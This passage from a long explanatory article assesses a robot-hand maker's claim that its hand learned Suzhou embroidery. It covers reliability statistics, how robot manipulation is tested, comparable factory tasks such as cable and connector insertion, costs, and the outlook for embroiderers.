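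0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66 per cent. If the hand could try each task a second time with the same chance of success, the figure would rise to 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent. Retries are therefore very valuable, but silk does not always allow them. A strand that missed the eye can have another go, while one that snapped is gone.

Stitching is more demanding because there are so many stitches. At 99 per cent per stitch, the chance of 200 in a row without a fault is

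0.99^200 = 0.134

or about 13 per cent. That sounds worse than it is, since the average number of faults would be only two, and an embroiderer can unpick a bad stitch. On the peony by Yao Jianping's team, with its nearly 290,000 stitches, the same rate would mean about 2,900 faults to find and repair. To have a 90 per cent chance of 200 clean stitches, the hand could make only about one fault in every 1,900.

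These sums start from a known success rate. In practice, testers have to estimate the rate from a limited number of attempts, and a short run of successes is weaker evidence than most people expect. After n successes in a row, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

"At 95 per cent confidence" means that a hand with a failure rate above the limit would manage such a run less than one time in 20. For 30 successes, the formula gives a limit of 9.5 per cent. A shortcut for longer runs is to divide 3 by the number of successes, which gives 10 per cent here. A limit of 1 per cent takes about 300 successes in a row. Showing that the hand makes no more than one fault in 1,900 stitches takes about 5,700 faultless stitches, or 95 hours of sewing at a stitch a minute.

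By the same formula, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. The two or three splits the hand did alone would lower the limit to 78 or 63 per cent, if it attempted no others. If Agilink picked them from a larger number of attempts, the formula doesn't apply and the limit could be higher.

### How others test robot manipulation

Researchers have been working on fairer tests, mainly for robots with simple grippers. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions tested policies on the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator could choose any task and arrangement of objects. They then ran two policies without knowing which was which and recorded which did better. The project ranked seven policies from more than 600 of these comparisons, and the ranking was more accurate than those from conventional tests at a central site. Developers can't tune a policy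 to a known test because the evaluators choose the tasks, and evaluators can't favour a policy because they don't know which one is running.

RoboChallenge, which the Chinese robotics company Dexmal and the AI company Hugging Face launched in October 2025, uses fixed tasks instead. Developers connect their policies over the internet to robots in a test laboratory. The first set has 30 tabletop tasks, with ten attempts at each. In the first results, the best policy, π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in about 43 per cent of attempts. Newer policies have scored higher. Dexmal also develops policies, so it is not an entirely neutral host, but developers at least do not run the trials of their own systems. Ten attempts are too few to measure performance on any single task precisely, since a policy with a failure rate of 26 per cent could still succeed in all ten.

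Five-fingered hands have had public contests. People's Daily's *Getting a grip* (2026) describes a dexterous-hand competition at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, where the winning pair of hands picked up a screwdriver and fastened 18 screws in under five minutes, or less than 17 seconds a screw. Competitors can't hide a bad run in a contest as easily as in their own films. But the winner is the competitor that did best on the day, so its result is probably better than its usual performance.

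A long livestream also makes failures hard to hide, although the company still chooses the task. AgiBot, Agilink's former parent, says it streamed its G2 robot checking tablets alongside workers on a production line for about 100 hours in total in late June, according to Robotics 24/7's *AGIBOT rolls off 15,000th robot from production line*. Viewers could in principle have counted the robot's mistakes.

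Agilink itself did something similar on 29 October, when it showed its factory trial by live link to an audience at AgiBot's annual event. On most of the six points, this was far better evidence than the embroidery film. The company gave a time per round and a success rate of 98 per cent, and testers disturbed the robot on purpose. Jiang does not say how many rounds the success rate is based on. Ziniu News reports that the robot can work for eight hours without a break, which is about 56 rounds at 8 minutes 30 seconds each. If the success rate came from one such shift, the robot failed once, and its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 8 per cent.

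Jiang also reports that Agilink has cut a fault rate from nearly 10 per cent to under 0.5 per cent. This seems to refer to hands breaking down rather than failing at tasks, so it can't be used to estimate how often a hand drops a needle. The factory trial also used a hand with linkages, and the parts it handled were rigid. The trial shows that Agilink can measure reliability, but it doesn't show how reliable the embroidering hand is.

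An outsider could run a similar trial of the embroidery by bringing an unfamiliar needle and silk, asking for 30 threadings and 200 stitches, and recording every failure and every time a person stepped in. At two minutes per threading and one minute per stitch, the robot would need four hours and 20 minutes.

### What a short film can fairly show

Agilink could reasonably reply that it never claimed reliability. In the opening of its English release, the company announces that Fu has taught the hand some basic techniques, but doesn't claim that the hand can perform them all day. One real success is enough to show that something is possible. If the hand once put a strand of silk through an eye 0.15 mm wide, its joints can reach the necessary positions and its fingertips can hold thread gently enough. Engineers often film a new mechanism long before it is ready for customers, and doing so isn't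 dishonest.

The company's chief executive, Qiao Tianjie, makes much the same distinction. Ziniu News reports that in October he divided the industry's development into two phases. In the first, companies competed to make attractive demonstrations. In the second, which he thinks has now begun, customers look at speed, success rate, stability and value for money. The embroidery film belongs to the first phase. *From robotic arms to dexterous hands* (2026), a video report by the state news agency Xinhua, took a similar view of the whole field in August. It said that the hands worked at the show, but that making them reliable elsewhere was the real challenge.

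This defence is stronger for the hand's mechanism than for the robot's learning. If a person was operating the hand throughout, the film would still be good evidence that the OmniHand 3 Ultra can manipulate silk, but not that the robot had learned to embroider, which is the claim in the release's headline. The robot probably did learn at least some of how to pick up the thread, given Liu's account of the training. Whether the headline is true of threading and stitching depends on how Agilink controlled the hand during filming.

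## Where the same skills are wanted

Factories have little use for a robot that embroiders, but many still pay people to insert thin, flexible parts into small holes. Antipov suggests that the skills in Agilink's film could be used in industry to lay wires, assemble flexible parts and handle small components. Agilink had already made a similar argument after its hand made a balloon dog at a conference in Vienna in June. In *Beyond Dexterity*, the company says delicate assembly and household tasks pose the same difficulty, because the object changes shape in the robot's grip.

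TARS Robotics has been more specific about the purpose of its own embroidering humanoid. According to Plant Automation Technology (2025), TARS presented the stitching in December 2025 as a step towards assembling wire harnesses, the bundles of cables and connectors that carry power and signals in cars and electronics. *From Mind to Hand* (2026), a TARS paper, describes the company's A1 robot inserting harness connectors at a conference stand about six months later. When staff moved the port mid-task, the robot located it again and adjusted its plan. This doesn't show that practising embroidery helped the robot learn the job.

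### A motor cable and a silk strand

On a production line in Pohang, South Korea, skilled workers used to push three power cables into holes in each electric motor's circuit board and solder them. Machines already did most of the other steps. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a two-armed robot took over the cable work. The researchers all work for Neuromeka, the robot company whose factory hosted the trial.

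A worker first loads the motor cores and puts the cables in a holder. One robot arm, with a two-finger gripper, picks up a core lying at a random angle, sets it in a seat and inserts the cables. The other arm does the soldering. The robot plays back fixed movements wherever the parts are always in the same place, and uses trained policies for the rest. The policy for cable insertion was trained on 185 demonstrations, less than 20 minutes in total.

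The table compares the job with embroidery, using the earlier estimates for split silk.

| | Motor cables | Suzhou silk |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance in the hole | 0.3–0.6 mm | about 0.08 mm for a quarter strand in a 0.15 mm eye |
| When the tip misses the hole | The cable pushes back measurably | The strand folds almost without resistance |
| Load | The soldered cables must hold 2.5 kg for a minute (about 25 N) | A one-sixteenth strand breaks at about 0.3 N |
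| Fingers used | Two | Several for splitting, two or three for the needle |
| Time | 159 s per motor | Not published |
| Success | 322 of 324 cables | Not published |

A robot that can thread a needle has some of the skills this job needs. It can find the tip of something that bends differently each time, grip it near the end, line it up with a hole and try again after a miss. The motor line has no task like splitting a strand or laying one stitch beside another. The job also needs less delicacy than working with silk, because the clearance is several times as wide and a cable can survive being squeezed too hard.

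The robot still needed touch because its cameras could not reliably show when a cable had stuck. Kim and colleagues put a force sensor under the motor rather than in the fingers. When it registered too much force, the robot pulled the cable back by 2.5 to 4 mm and tried again. This method would not work with a split strand of silk, which buckles far too easily.

In both failures, the software registered the cable as fully inserted too early, and the cable later came loose. An embroidery robot could make a similar mistake with a strand that has passed behind the needle. Kim and colleagues report a success rate of 99.4 per cent of cables. Counted by motor, the rate would be 98 or 99 per cent, depending on whether the two loose cables belonged to the same motor.

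They also ran a small blind comparison of the kind that would be useful for Fu's stitches and the robot's. Fifty people looked at six soldered motors, two by the robot and four by workers, and each picked the two with the best-looking joints. The robot's motors received 78 per cent of the votes, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Two motors are too few to show that the robot solders better in general, but it can evidently do neat work.

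### Speed and cost

Experienced workers took 141 seconds per motor, or 47 seconds per cable, including soldering. Yu and colleagues' needle-threading robot took two or three minutes to thread one needle. A hand working at that pace would slow down the motor line, even if it looked impressive on film.

Kim and colleagues' robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. It averaged one every 172 seconds because it slowed down or stopped whenever someone came close. Over an eight-hour shift, the robot would make about 167 motors, and a Korean factory worker, who takes a ten-minute break every hour, would make about 170.

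The larger gain is in the worker's time. Before the trial, one person spent about 319 seconds on each motor, running a machine that dips circuit boards, soldering the cables and testing the result. With the robot soldering, the other two tasks take about 156 seconds, less than the robot's 172 seconds. If the worker can keep up with loading and testing, the same person could produce nearly twice as many motors.

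A dexterous hand could easily cost more than it saved on this line. If a factory paid 39,900 yuan for one, the starting price of Unitree's similar hand, and it lasted the 100,000 cycles that Agilink's chief executive gives as typical, each cycle would cost about 0.40 yuan. A motor requires at least four grasps, one for the core and three for the cables, so wear would cost 1.60 yuan per motor. The robot saves about 163 seconds of soldering and related work, worth about 1.40 yuan at a wage of 30 yuan an hour. Wear alone would cancel that saving, even before the cost of the arms and software. Higher wages or cheap replacement fingers would change the result, but a two-finger gripper costs less and has fewer parts to wear out.

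That leaves a narrower market for a hand like the OmniHand 3 Ultra. It makes most sense where one robot has to do many different jobs, or where a gripper can't do the job.

### Ribbon cables, car connectors and circuits on film

Flat ribbon cables have more in common with split silk, because their wires are joined side by side and moving one disturbs its neighbours. Machines already cut and strip these cables and attach the metal terminals, but people still push most of the terminals into their plastic housings. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this step without a robot hand, a camera or a force sensor.

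Their machine feeds the cable through a grooved guide that spreads out six terminals at each end. The terminals are only 2 to 2.5 mm apart, and some tilt by more than 10 degrees. Using a technique copied from people, the machine then rests the edge of the housing against the terminals and turns the housing as it slides, which lines up all the tips at once. A rocking movement works the terminals past the catches inside, and a clamp holds the cable for the final push.

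The machine succeeded in 67 of 80 trials and took 33 seconds per cable at half speed. It failed about one time in six, which is too often for a factory, but Choi and colleagues believe it is the first machine to do the job. Their approach resembles that of the embroidery machine's designers, who changed the stitch so that the machine didn't need fingers. If a part is always the same, engineers may do better to build its shape into a guide than to teach a hand to handle it.

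Car factories have a stronger case for adaptable robots, because wire harnesses and their connectors come in so many types. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026), a robot learned from human demonstrations to push plugs into sockets, using a force sensor and one black-and-white camera. It succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts on average across five car connectors, with misalignments of up to 20 mm and 10 degrees. Similar methods could teach a robot to embroider. However, fully inserting a car connector typically takes tens of newtons, which is close to or beyond the 30 newtons that the OmniHand's fingertips can measure. A film about silk is no evidence that the hand can push that hard and stay accurate.

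Flexible circuits, the subject of Antipov's headline, come closest to silk in how light a touch they need. They are commonly made with a plastic film called polyimide. If 10 mm of a strip 10 mm wide and 0.1 mm thick sticks out from the robot's fingers, the earlier formula predicts that it will buckle at about 0.06 newtons. That is 12 times the smallest force Agilink says the fingertips can register, so the hand should be able to detect the film touching the connector before it folds. On these figures, inserting film is considerably easier than threading split silk. It is probably the best industrial use for the skills used in the embroidery, but a factory trial would still have to show that the hand can do it quickly enough.

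Many of the factory robots that companies publicised in 2026, including the Agilink hands that helped to assemble other hands, handled rigid objects. At a Longcheer factory in Nanchang, AgiBot's G2 robots load tablets into test equipment and take them out. AgiBot says that engineers installed the robots within 36 hours, that the line handles about 3,000 tablets per shift, and that stoppages reduce production by less than 4 per cent. In the same July announcement, AgiBot's president, Peng Zhihui, said the industry should stop judging robots by whether they can complete an impressive demonstration once.

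### The sewing robot in Kunshan

A robot in Kunshan, a city within the greater Suzhou area, works with cloth every day. China Radio International's Hindi service, which called the robot a "tailor" in its headline, reported in November 2026 that Chenfeng Group had been running it with a template sewing machine for seven months without serious trouble.

In template sewing, someone clamps the fabric between two plastic plates with slots cut along the seams, and the sewing machine moves the plates so that its needle follows the slots. The plates hold the cloth flat and in place, so nobody has to guide it by hand. The robot presumably loads and unloads the plates, but the report is a set of captioned photographs and does not explain this or give figures for output or faults.

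The Kunshan installation is therefore evidence for a different approach from Agilink's. Chenfeng made the cloth something a robot can handle like a rigid board and left the stitching to a conventional machine. If the report is accurate, its seven months of operation are a far longer test than any robot hand has had with a needle.

### Who buys Agilink's hands

Agilink says it has shipped 15,000 hands, but most of them probably aren't doing work as delicate as embroidery. Gasgoo's *AgiBot' Dexterous Hand Subsidiary Completes Two Consecutive Funding Rounds* (2026) lists their uses as manufacturing, warehouse sorting, data collection and training, education and research, and commercial services. It gives no breakdown, so the number used for research and data collection is unknown.

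There are reasons to think it is large. AgiBot introduced the Ultra-M as a hand for training AI, teleoperation, recording demonstrations and handling objects that need careful control of contact. The first three uses mostly produce data or software, not goods. The glove maker MANUS (2026) shows a simpler OmniHand in a similar role, copying the movements of someone wearing MANUS gloves while a computer records them.

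AgiBot's robots are also likely to use the hands. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), AgiBot shipped more than 5,100 robots in 2025. The company says they were used in performances, guided tours, shops, manufacturing, research and data collection. Most of the demand for humanoid robots that year came from performances, research and data collection.

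Some customers buy robot hands to collect data for training skills the hands don't yet have. These sales may lead to better robots, but this demand could shrink quickly if the resulting policies don't work well enough in factories. Total shipments are therefore a poor guide to how much useful work the hands do.

### What the robot could mean for Suzhou's embroiderers

Machines can already stitch a simple flower far faster than Suzhou's embroiderers, so the embroiderers need to sell something else, and some sell designs. Yang reports that Zhang Xue's work with brands includes making limited-edition collectibles and adapting embroidery designs into patterns for wider commercial use. The patterns let him earn money without making every stitch himself. His mother still embroiders detailed copies of classical paintings, and others in the trade are moving into teaching, visitor experiences and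 online platforms.

A robot that makes one careful stitch at a time will not threaten any of this soon. It would be too slow to make cheap goods, and many buyers of expensive pieces presumably want to know that a person made them.

If the robots improved, embroidery work could come to be divided as it is in Mazhuang, a village in Xuzhou, another part of Jiangsu province, that is known for its scented sachets. People's Daily Online's *Embroidery improves livelihoods for rural artisans in E China's Jiangsu* (2026) reports that machines there cut the fabric and weave the patterns, while embroiderers finish the edges and stuff the sachets with herbs. The village's annual sales grew from under 2 million yuan to over 20 million in about eight years, and nearly 100 embroiderers work at its new industrial park. The park has been open for just over half a year, so its machines can't explain most of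 that growth. The jobs are welcome, but sewing edges and filling sachets takes much less of an embroiderer's skill than making the pattern does.

Agilink's robot might be more welcome as an assistant, because three of the four skills it practised are preparation. By the earlier estimate, a length of silk lasts about 40 stitches, so embroidering the peony, which has nearly 290,000 stitches, would have meant threading a needle more than 7,000 times. At five seconds a stitch, an embroiderer uses up a length in 200 seconds, so a robot that could split a strand and thread a needle in three minutes would just keep up with her. If it rarely failed, it would help someone like Fu, whose eyesight has suffered from decades of close work.

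It is unclear whether Suzhou lacks apprentices. Fu's daughter has taken up the craft, and Zhang is the fourth generation of his family to practise it, but journalists tend to visit successful families. Mazhuang has attracted six young sachet designers since 2025, and the granddaughter of one of its embroiderers came home after university to start a business. This is encouraging for design, but it is weak evidence of how many people will spend years learning to split silk.

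Embroiderers' own views of the robot are missing from the coverage.

### Recording a master's hands

Fu knows much of her craft by touch and might struggle to put it into words. A learner can read that silk should be held lightly, but a glove with touch sensors could record how lightly Fu holds it and how her grip changes just before a strand breaks. A learner wearing the same glove could then compare her grip with Fu's. The recordings would be worth making even if no robot ever used them.

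An ordinary hard drive could hold the touch data for the whole peony. A glove with 746 touch points, like Agilink's, would produce about half a gigabyte an hour if each point were read 100 times a second at two bytes per reading. The peony's roughly 400 hours of work would therefore take about 215 gigabytes. Video would need more.

The recordings should include mistakes. For the balloon dog, Agilink mapped the movements of professional balloon artists to the robot's hands, including how the artists recovered when something went wrong. How a master frees a snagged strand may be as valuable to a learner as her perfect stitch, and is much harder to find in a polished teaching video. The masters would have a fair claim to a share of the money if a company sold robots trained on recordings of their hands.

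The main objection is that movements are only part of the craft. A recording might show Fu changing to a thinner strand near the edge of a petal, but not what she saw that prompted the change. It also wouldn't show her habit of going out to study flowers before she stitches them. He Xiyujin of the hand maker BrainCo similarly says of robots in China Electronics News that, without the ability to make decisions, even the most advanced hand can only carry out preset actions.

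Filming the cloth along with the hands, and asking Fu to explain her choices as she works, could recover some of the missing judgment. The stitches she unpicked would be especially informative. But even a thorough archive would preserve the craft only as one person practised it at one time, and Suzhou embroidery has kept changing. The loose, seemingly disordered stitching that Pu Fengjuan took up dates only from the 1930s, so a perfect recording of every master alive in 1920 would not have included it.
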